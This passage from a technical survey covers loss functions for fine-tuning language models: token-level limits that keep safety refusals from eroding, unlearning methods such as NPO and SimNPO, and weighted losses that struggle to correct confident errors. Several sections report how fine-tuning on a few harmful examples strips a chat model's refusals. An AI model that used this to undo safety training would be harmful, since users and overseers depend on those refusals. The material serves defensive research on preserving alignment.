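Suppose the aligned model gives a harmful answer's opening word a probability of 0.0001. Raising that probability to 0.01 takes more than 500 times as many small steps as under NLL when b = 2, but only about 14% more when b = 0.1. The weight never reaches zero, so the loss slows this change but doesn't prevent it.

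### Why the opening tokens get the tightest limit

Qi and colleagues set b to 0.5 for the first token of an answer, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They had found that safety training mostly changes how answers begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 5.4% when the researchers began its answers with "I cannot fulfill". Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also report that the changes from safety training are concentrated in early positions.

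Ordinary fine-tuning also makes its largest updates on these tokens. A chat model often gives high probability to a stock opening such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a customer's examples begin with the answer. This is a confident conflict even though both openings are acceptable, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates also affect refusals. When they fine-tuned a chat model on dialogue summaries, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, then only to 25.5% after more than 600.

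Those first steps are a problem for the new loss too, because every weight starts at 1. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the effect of this warm-up on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with, then its score on the new task, if any.

| Fine-tuning data | SFT | SFT, warm-up | Token limits | Token limits, warm-up |
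|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 / 51.7 | 3.8 / 51.9 | 23.1 / 50.2 | 3.2 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 / 99.1 | 3.3 / 99.1 | 2.0 / 98.6 | 3.2 / 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3 / 41.7 | 2.9 / 41.6 | 3.1 / 37.2 | 2.0 / 37.4 |

The token limits provided most of the protection against harmful examples, and warm-up alone provided none. On the harmless datasets, warm-up alone provided nearly all of the protection without reducing task performance. The limits lowered the mathematics score by about four points, roughly a quarter of SFT's gain over the starting score of 25.5%. They caused no such drop on a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

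Applying one value of b to every token worked less well. With b at 0.1, the model trained on harmful examples still complied with 86.2% of harmful requests. With b at 2, it complied with 0.5%, but a model trained on mathematics with the same setting scored only 2.1%. That is far below the starting score, so the tight limit must have done more than keep the model from changing.

### Newer models and longer training

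In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) retested the token limits on newer models. They mixed 500 harmful examples with 4,500 mathematics problems and compared the limits with their own method, PACT. PACT first finds the 50 tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", whose probability on harmful questions was raised most by safety training. It then penalises departures from the aligned model's probabilities for those tokens throughout the answer. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that drew an unsafe answer, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

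| Model | Before training | SFT | Token limits | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 / 56.6 | 94.5 / 81.7 | 80.0 / 56.0 | 29.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 / 73.4 | 87.0 / 75.6 | 78.5 / 77.6 | 0.0 / 75.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 / 73.5 | 86.0 / 75.7 | 42.5 / 78.6 | 14.5 / 79.8 |

The token limits protected these models much less, and Qwen gained nothing in mathematics. The result depends on the safety test, since on another test, StrongREJECT, the limits cut Qwen's unsafe answers from 71.3% to 10.9%. The length of training may also matter, because a limit that only slows change should weaken over a longer run. Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples took at most 50 steps, while this one took about 7,500 with much smaller batches.

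Limiting change in the first five tokens also suits only models whose safety behaviour is concentrated there. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models with DPO in stages. This suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. Qi and colleagues' setting of b = 0.1 would offer almost no protection at those positions.

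### Removing knowledge without collapse

In unlearning, the developer tries to remove private, copyrighted or hazardous material from a model. The ideal result is a model retrained without that material, but retraining usually costs too much. The simplest substitute is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by minimising ln P, where P is the probability of the unwanted answer.

Gradient ascent on a single token pushes the target's logit down with strength 1 − p. This push grows as the model forgets, so training keeps disturbing the shared parameters long after the model has forgotten the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and its output became gibberish.

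Their method, NPO, drops the preferred answer from DPO and keeps only the rejected one. Here r is the whole answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning:

loss = −(2/b) ln σ(−b ln r) = (2/b) ln(1 + r^b)

Differentiating with respect to ln P gives the weight on the gradient-ascent update:

w = 2r^b/(1 + r^b)

With b = 1, the weight is 1 at r = 1, 0.18 at r = 0.1 and 0.02 at r = 0.01. This weight is the safety weight with r replaced by 1/r.

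The fading weight greatly slows the drift. If each step lowers ln P in proportion to the weight, gradient ascent needs the same number of steps for every tenfold cut in P, while NPO with b = 1 needs roughly ten times as many steps for each cut as for the previous one. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier, whose distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. As b approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

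NPO was tested on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned on all of them, then trained to forget some. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the resulting model with one that never saw the authors to be forgotten, so a value below 0.05 means the two are clearly different. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary NLL on the data to be kept, exceeded 0.05 while preserving most of the model's general ability.

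### Easy and hard examples

NPO's ratio measures how far an answer has fallen, which isn't the same as how much the model still knows. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call this reference model bias. Their alternative, SimNPO, borrows SimPO's average log-probability and drops the reference. If q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer of L tokens, the weight in its usual form is

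w = (1/L) × 2q^b/(1 + q^b)

The table compares the two weights for one-token answers at b = 1.

| Starting probability | Current probability | NPO weight | SimNPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

Unlike SimNPO, NPO starts by giving the same weight to an answer the model barely knew as to one it had memorised. Fan and colleagues also argue that NPO gives memorised answers less weight because their reference probability is higher. That can't be true at the start, when, as they point out elsewhere, every NPO weight is 1. A memorised answer gets less weight than a barely known one only once its probability has fallen by a larger factor.

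In their most direct experiment, they split the authors to be forgotten (5% of the total) into two halves, trained the starting model on only one half, and then applied each method to both.

| Measure | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| General ability | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

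NPO failed on the half that mattered and did more damage elsewhere. However, a low score on this measure doesn't always mean that knowledge remains, since the starting model scored only 0.01 on authors it had never seen.

Fan and colleagues also split the answers by length, and NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. This is weaker evidence, because both values are well above 0.05 and forget quality is a p-value, which is a poor measure of distance. The methods were closer on the standard version of the task, in which the model had seen all the authors. SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO 0.79, with almost equal general ability (0.58 and 0.57).

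### How the two methods compare now

Both methods are still in use. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that they achieved much better forget quality on TOFU than prompt-based methods. Which of the two is better depends on the purpose. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) gave eight methods equal tuning and scored them on three criteria, where a higher forgetting score means less knowledge remains.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | General ability | Overall |
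|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

SimNPO ranked first overall. NPO ranked lower almost entirely because of its privacy score, which measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the data. NPO had made the answers much less likely than they would be in such a model. The overall score is a harmonic mean, and without privacy it would be 0.68 for NPO and 0.48 for SimNPO. On these results, a developer deleting someone's personal data would probably prefer SimNPO, while one removing dangerous knowledge might accept NPO's excess suppression.

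*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that SimNPO's loss, which drops the reference model, does nothing to limit drift from the original model. It found that general ability fell sharply even with a retain loss. NPO's fading weight doesn't fully protect general ability either. In an image-classification test in *IMU* (2025), NPO quickly cut accuracy on the unwanted images to about 2.4%, where it levelled off, but general performance kept falling, from 92.0% to 85.9%.

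### What the reference preserves

Using a reference model protects all of that model's existing behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose an aligned model wrongly refuses a harmless question about stopping a computer process, and gives the first word of the correct answer a probability of 0.001. With b = 2, the weight on that word falls to 0.02 by the time its probability reaches 0.01, as it would for a harmful answer. The limit is therefore tight on mistaken refusals, but it is loose where safety training had already failed. If the aligned model already gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, r can never exceed 2, and the weight never falls below 0.4.

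PACT's results show how much the reference model's behaviour matters. On a harmful training example, the reference, a frozen aligned model, predicts each token given a harmful question and the start of a harmful answer, which makes it less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues partly corrected this by mixing in the same model's predictions given the answer so far but not the question. In a test on news classification, this change cut unsafe answers on HarmBench from 51.5% to 10.5%, more than any other part of the method did.

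In unlearning, the reference model contains both the unwanted knowledge and everything worth keeping. NPO's ratio covers only the unwanted answers, and the retain loss trains the model to keep the rest. When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2, both general ability and forget quality improved, perhaps because the model kept the form of a sensible answer while losing the facts. At a weight of 5, general ability was higher still, but forget quality was lower.

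## Correcting errors the starting model is sure of

If the reference model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the refusal is harder to remove. Every objective that gives unlikely tokens little weight has the same drawback. When the model is confidently wrong, it gives the correct label a low probability, so the low weight slows the update that would correct the mistake.

### One correct token at 0.001

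Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001 and "Sydney" the remaining 0.999, and the label is "Canberra". To compare losses, let training act directly on the gap between the two logits. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step widens the gap in favour of "Canberra" by 0.02w(1 − p), where w is the token's weight and p its current probability. The number of steps needed to reach a probability of 0.5 is then

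50 ∫ dp / (w p (1 − p)²), from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5

| Rule | Starting weight | First push | Steps to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1 | 0.999 | 395 |
| Weight p, with a floor of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0999 | 3,070 |
| EAFT (entropy weight) | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 23,000 |
| DFT (weight p) | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 50,600 |
| Weight p, frozen at the start | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 395,000 |

Only the ratios between these step counts are meaningful, because a real run sees each example a few times and updates shared parameters instead of logits. DFT takes about 130 times as many steps as NLL, and almost 90% of them go to raising the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. The floor cuts the ratio to about 8. Raising DFT's learning rate by a factor of 130 would close the gap, but a token with probability 0.5 would then get an update about 65 times as large as under NLL.

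### Errors that outlast ordinary fine-tuning

By this calculation, plain SFT should have little trouble correcting a confident error. Xue and colleagues found that 15.3% of training examples remained unlearned after SFT, which gives some reason to doubt this. To look for confident errors, they gave the base model the training questions in multiple-choice form and flagged any question where it assigned a wrong option a probability above a set threshold.

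Conflicts with the base model made up 13.2% of the unlearned examples in their breakdown. If that share holds across their datasets, about 2% of all training examples stayed unlearned because they conflicted with the base model. This estimate is rough, partly because the breakdown defines a conflict differently, by how far SFT shifted the model's probabilities. It is odd to treat a large shift as a sign that an error resisted training, although the model could have moved from one wrong answer to another.

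To correct these errors, they continued pretraining the model on a mix of general text and reliable documents retrieved for each flagged question, then repeated SFT. Across four models and four question sets, the share of training questions in confident conflict fell from 9.3–15.2% to 6.8–11.2%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Even targeted documents therefore removed only about a quarter of the conflicts. It is unclear from the published rates whether the starting figures were measured before or after ordinary SFT, so they don't show what share of confident errors SFT alone would have left.

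A push of 0.999 might fail because it acts on a single phrasing. A model may learn to write "Canberra" after the training prompt and still pick Sydney when the same question comes with four options, the format Xue and colleagues used for retesting. Retrieved documents present a fact in many contexts and alongside related facts, and more passes over the same examples might not make up for the lack of that variety. On medical questions where the model lacked the knowledge, going from two passes to ten raised the share learned from 65.3% to 66.8%, while continued pretraining raised it to 82.1%. Confident errors could behave differently from missing knowledge, though.

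When Xue and colleagues applied continued pretraining to the open model OLMo2-7B, its scores also fell on all six general benchmarks, including by 3.5% on MMLU and 8.1% on its multilingual version. They suggest that the model was still absorbing information that contradicted what it knew. A control run on the same amount of unrelated text would show whether the corrections or the extra training caused the damage.

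### Facts that have changed

Diao and colleagues designed EAFT to extend a model's abilities without erasing existing ones. They advise against using it for knowledge editing, counterfactual training (their example is teaching a model that the sky is green) or correcting outdated facts. In each case the developer wants to override a confident belief, but EAFT would treat the necessary updates as conflicts and suppress them.

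They suggest that better calibration might stop the gate from also protecting confident hallucinations, but it would help only partly. Halving the logits in the example raises EAFT's starting weight from 0.0026 to 0.046, which makes the error easier to correct. But rescaling every logit also makes the model's correct beliefs easier to overwrite. Calibration would have to lower the model's confidence specifically where it is wrong, which a single temperature can't do.

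These limits follow from the formula. Diao and colleagues' experiments covered mathematics, medicine and tool use, so they don't measure how much more slowly EAFT corrects a false belief. On real users' factual questions, DFT lowered accuracy while SFT raised it. That is closer to such a test, but both these results and DFT's failure on the lettering puzzles mix confident errors with things the model simply didn't know.

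To test this directly, a developer could take facts the model knows and train it on false answers to a random half of them until it is as confident in the false answers as in the true ones. The developer would then fine-tune the model on labels that contradict it, using true labels for the planted errors and false labels for the other facts. For each loss, the developer would measure the share of planted errors corrected and the share of true beliefs lost. If a loss depends only on the model's probabilities, the two shares should be about equal, unless planted beliefs are easier to overwrite than ones from pretraining. A third group of facts that have changed since pretraining would help to check for that.

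### Putting back some of the push

The simplest fix is the floor in the first table, which sets the weight to the larger of p (or a power of p) and a constant c, so the push on an unlikely token never falls below c(1 − p). TALR combines a weight based on a power of p with such a floor. In Diao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it scored higher than DFT on all three models, at 64.4% against 63.5%, 59.5% against 55.3% and 40.0% against 36.4%. However, it never beat SFT, and on two of the three models it preserved less general ability than DFT. TALR differs from DFT in more than its floor, so these results can't isolate the floor's effect.

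*Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* introduces Spectrum-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, which interpolates between NLL and probability weighting and adapts the balance to the model's confidence. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and good results on general conversation. The effect on confident errors depends heavily on how a method blends the two weights, which are 1 for NLL and p for probability weighting. At p = 0.001, their arithmetic mean is about 0.5, which keeps half of the NLL gradient, while their geometric mean is about 0.03, which keeps only 3% of it.

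*Don't Force the Fit* starts from NLL instead and uses a bounded log-likelihood loss to limit the gradient from unlikely tokens, on the grounds that in reasoning data these are often matters of style. The loss has no setting to tune, and it improved results on reasoning benchmarks across several model sizes. The bound may still leave unlikely tokens with a more useful gradient than DFT does, but it can only slow the correction of confident errors relative to NLL.

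Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, object that DFT suppresses the strong signals a model needs in order to learn new knowledge. Their own token weight is

w = p if p < t
w = 1 if p ≥ t

In the GFT paper, a threshold t of about 0.7 worked best. The resulting weighting rule differs from DFT's only for tokens the model already finds likely, so "Canberra" would need the same 50,600 steps to reach a probability of 0.5. (The gradient printed in the paper contains an extra factor of 1/p, which would give unlikely tokens their full NLL weight, but the loss and the stated aim of damping such tokens imply the rule above.) Any help GFT gives in correcting confident errors must come from its other component, which rewards correct answers.

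#### A weight that peaks in the middle

*InfoSFT* has a more elaborate theory behind its weight:

w = p × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p)), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

The weight is 0.0095 at p = 0.001, peaks at 1.31 when p is about 0.57, and is zero above 0.93. So at the start, "Canberra" gets more than nine times the weight it gets under DFT. It needs about 6,100 steps to reach p = 0.5, which is an eighth as many as under DFT but still about 15 times as many as under NLL.

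The goal of the derivation is to find the change that brings the model closest to the whole population of expert answers when the training data contain only one of them. The best change raises the log-odds of the observed answer by logit(p*) − logit(p), where p* is the share of experts who would give that answer. If nearly all experts say Canberra, p* is high and the change is large, but if the label is a rare slip, p* is close to zero and the answer's probability should hardly rise. This ideal rule would therefore distinguish a confident error from a bad label. But p* is unknown, so the method replaces it with 0.93, a value based on the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers. Because that constant is the same for every label, it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

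The training step also differs from the theory. The ideal update changes the log-odds directly and would raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.001 to 0.93 in one step. The practical version multiplies this change by p, because an ordinary policy gradient contains that factor, so the update is very small for an unlikely token. The method is therefore less effective at correcting confident errors than the theory suggests.

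*InfoSFT* reports strong results when the material isn't too unfamiliar to the model. After training on NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.7% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, with InfoSFT, 65.4% with DFT and 53.4% with SFT. Llama-3.1-8B solved 27.8% with InfoSFT, 15.5% with DFT and 24.0% with SFT. The models always picked the most likely token in these tests, and SFT also beat DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under that rule. This supports the suspicion that some of DFT's apparent advantage in mathematics comes from sharper sampling, though DFT stayed well ahead of SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model.

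The results were different when *InfoSFT* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 reasoning traces that open with a special marker the model had hardly ever produced. The last column gives the share of AIME problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | AMC (%) | AIME (%) | AIME, eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 16.3 | 33.3 |
| SFT, one pass | 49.2 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
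| SFT, two passes | 52.4 | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| DFT | 38.1 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| InfoSFT | 47.5 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| SFT, then DFT | 33.6 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then InfoSFT | 50.9 | 20.8 | 50.0 |

Neither weighted loss taught the model the new format, because both gave the marker almost no weight. One pass of SFT made the format likely enough for InfoSFT to work with. Training with NLL first and a selective weight afterwards may work better than any single formula, at least when the developer trusts the data, because the first pass gives wrong labels full weight. However, an unfamiliar format is easier to learn than a correction to a false belief, so this approach may work less well for correcting errors.

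#### Less weight for examples that don't fit

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, go further than DFT in trusting the model. They keep its token weights and multiply the loss on the whole example by

exp(−max(0, c))

where c is the number of standard deviations by which the example's average loss per token exceeds the batch mean. An example two standard deviations above the mean keeps 14% of its DFT update. If the answer is the single word "Canberra", the first push falls from 0.0010 to 0.00014.

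After 3,000 training steps, the method also periodically selects a few examples with the highest running losses and may replace their answers with ones sampled from the model. The procedure as described doesn't check whether the new answers are correct, so a model that is wrongly sure that an answer is "Sydney" would sample "Sydney" and then be trained on it.

With rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 12.7% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 11.0% for DFT and 6.3% for SFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rewriting from the start gave 30.7%, below DFT's 31.6%, while rewriting only after a warm-up gave 33.4%. The last figure is doubtful, since the benchmark scores printed for that model average 36.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure of early rewriting to the model reinforcing itself too soon. Waiting helps if the model has become more accurate by then, but if an error survives the warm-up,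 rewriting could still replace the correction with that error.

### Why the model's own numbers can't settle it

A confident error and a bad label can have the same target probability, entropy, target rank, and gap between the target and the top token. A floor of 0.1 therefore makes both the correction of "Sydney" to "Canberra" and a bad label's change of "Canberra" to "Sydney" 16 times as fast as under DFT.

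The share of wrong labels can still help the developer choose a weight for a whole dataset. But to treat the two cases differently, the developer needs information that depends on which city is the capital.

Suppose 1,000 labels contradict near-certain predictions, and half of those labels are right. A checker that passes 95% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones would pass 475 right labels and 25 wrong ones. The developer could train on the 500 that passed at full NLL strength and drop the other 500, losing only 25 useful corrections.

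The checker has to be independent of the label. A checker that compares each training answer with the same faulty answer key will pass all 1,000 labels. A second language model may make the same mistake as the first. Mathematics and programming have many easy checks, such as recomputing an answer or running a program against tests. For a fact like who holds a political office, the developer usually has to check a dated, reliable document, which again requires retrieval.

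### Rewarding correct answers

GFT adds outside evidence by comparing several answers to the same question. In the main experiments, each group had eight answers, with one from the training data, three from a stronger model and four from the model in training. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and GFT turns the rewards into normalized advantages, as GRPO does. It then multiplies each answer's token-weighted loss by that answer's advantage, A.

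If the first four answers are "Canberra" and the model's own four are "Sydney", a correct scoring rule gives A = +1 to each "Canberra" and −1 to each "Sydney". If the training answer is "Melbourne" and the other seven are "Canberra", "Melbourne" gets −2.6 and training makes it less likely. An independent scorer reverses the update on a bad label, which none of the weights in the previous sections can do.

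Including a known answer also gives the model something to learn from on problems it never solves. Accuracy on three mathematics tests averaged 45.6% when each group of eight answers contained two demonstrations and six answers from the model. It averaged 30.8% with only the model's own answers and 24.8% with only demonstrations, probably because demonstrations nearly all earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare.

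The update is in the right direction, but it is small. At p = 0.001, "Canberra" still has a token weight of 0.001. "Sydney" has a weight of 1, but lowering ln p pushes its logit down by only 1 − p, which is also 0.001 when the model is nearly certain of it. So GFT would begin correcting this error about as slowly as DFT, per answer. A verifier can establish the direction of the update, but the developer must still choose a loss that makes the update large enough.

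Gan and colleagues tested the two components separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.3 | 60.7 | 24.6 |
| Token weight only | 35.8 | 63.9 | 26.6 |
| Rewarded groups only | 42.8 | 66.0 | 27.8 |
| Both | 46.1 | 70.5 | 30.5 |

The rewarded groups contributed more than the token weight did on all three tests. They added new answers as well as rewards, so their contribution can't all be attributed to the scorer. Teacher answers seem to account for only a small part of it, since a version of GFT without them scored 42.2% on AMC 2023 and 68.1% on MATH.

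### Suppressing errors that a verifier has found

The other way to apply a strong push is to use a loss that is strongest where the model is confident. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, do this in a method called OXA. It trains on two sets of solutions, both checked against known answers. One contains correct solutions from a stronger model that the starting model finds unlikely. The other contains wrong solutions, sampled from a lightly fine-tuned copy, that the starting model finds likely. The loss is

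average of −ln p over the correct solutions + α × average of −ln(1 − p) over the wrong ones

The second term is called unlikelihood loss. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), which becomes a downward push of strength p on the token's logit. For "Sydney" at p = 0.999, the push is 0.999, compared with 0.001 for GFT's penalty.

Suppressing a wrong answer doesn't by itself teach the right one. Pushing one token down raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model gives "Sydney" 0.90, "Melbourne" 0.09 and the correct answer, "Canberra", 0.01, then pushing "Sydney" down by 0.90 pushes "Melbourne" up by 0.81 and "Canberra" up by only 0.09. The model would first replace one wrong city with another, so OXA also needs the correct solutions.

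Mu and colleagues began with 2.6 million mathematics solutions, removed the roughly 600,000 that failed verification, and chose 50,000 unlikely solutions from the rest. They compared these with 50,000 random solutions (SFT) and the 50,000 most likely ones. Each cell gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, then the share of problems solved at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model | 1.5B, after RL | 7B, after RL |
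|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest solutions | 18.1 / 59.1 | 30.4 / 69.8 | 19.4 / 59.5 | 33.5 / 66.4 |
| Random solutions | 20.2 / 64.0 | 35.7 / 76.6 | 22.7 / 62.9 | 37.8 / 75.8 |
| Unlikely, correct solutions | 26.2 / 69.0 | 38.8 / 80.6 | 28.4 / 68.2 | 41.3 / 76.6 |
| The same, with suppression | 25.6 / 69.4 | 37.0 / 79.1 | 29.0 / 68.8 | 41.3 / 74.5 |

Favouring unlikely solutions helped, contrary to what one would expect from FLOW or DFT. The selection also favoured longer solutions, but long solutions to which the model gave high probability did much worse, so length doesn't explain the result. Choosing equally unlikely solutions without verifying them would show how much of the gain depends on the verifier.

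Suppressing confident errors did little to improve accuracy. It lowered the average by 0.6 and 1.8 points before reinforcement learning, and raised it by 0.6 and 0 points afterwards. This is a weak test of the idea because α was only 0.0001, which makes the push against "Sydney" about a tenth the size of DFT's tiny first push towards "Canberra". Mu and colleagues kept α small for stability. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising it to 0.0003 cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 35.4% to 26.7%.

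This fragility may arise partly because the verifier checks only the final answer, while the loss lowers the probability of every token in the solution. A wrong solution thousands of tokens long contains mostly sound algebra and ordinary English, with perhaps one bad step, and lowering the probability of all of it damages skills the model needs. Similarly, a solution can look likely overall and still contain a token the model would never have generated. A question with a one-word answer avoids both problems because the verifier checks the very token that is wrong. If the label "Canberra" is confirmed, a developer could apply NLL to it and unlikelihood loss to "Sydney", both at full strength.
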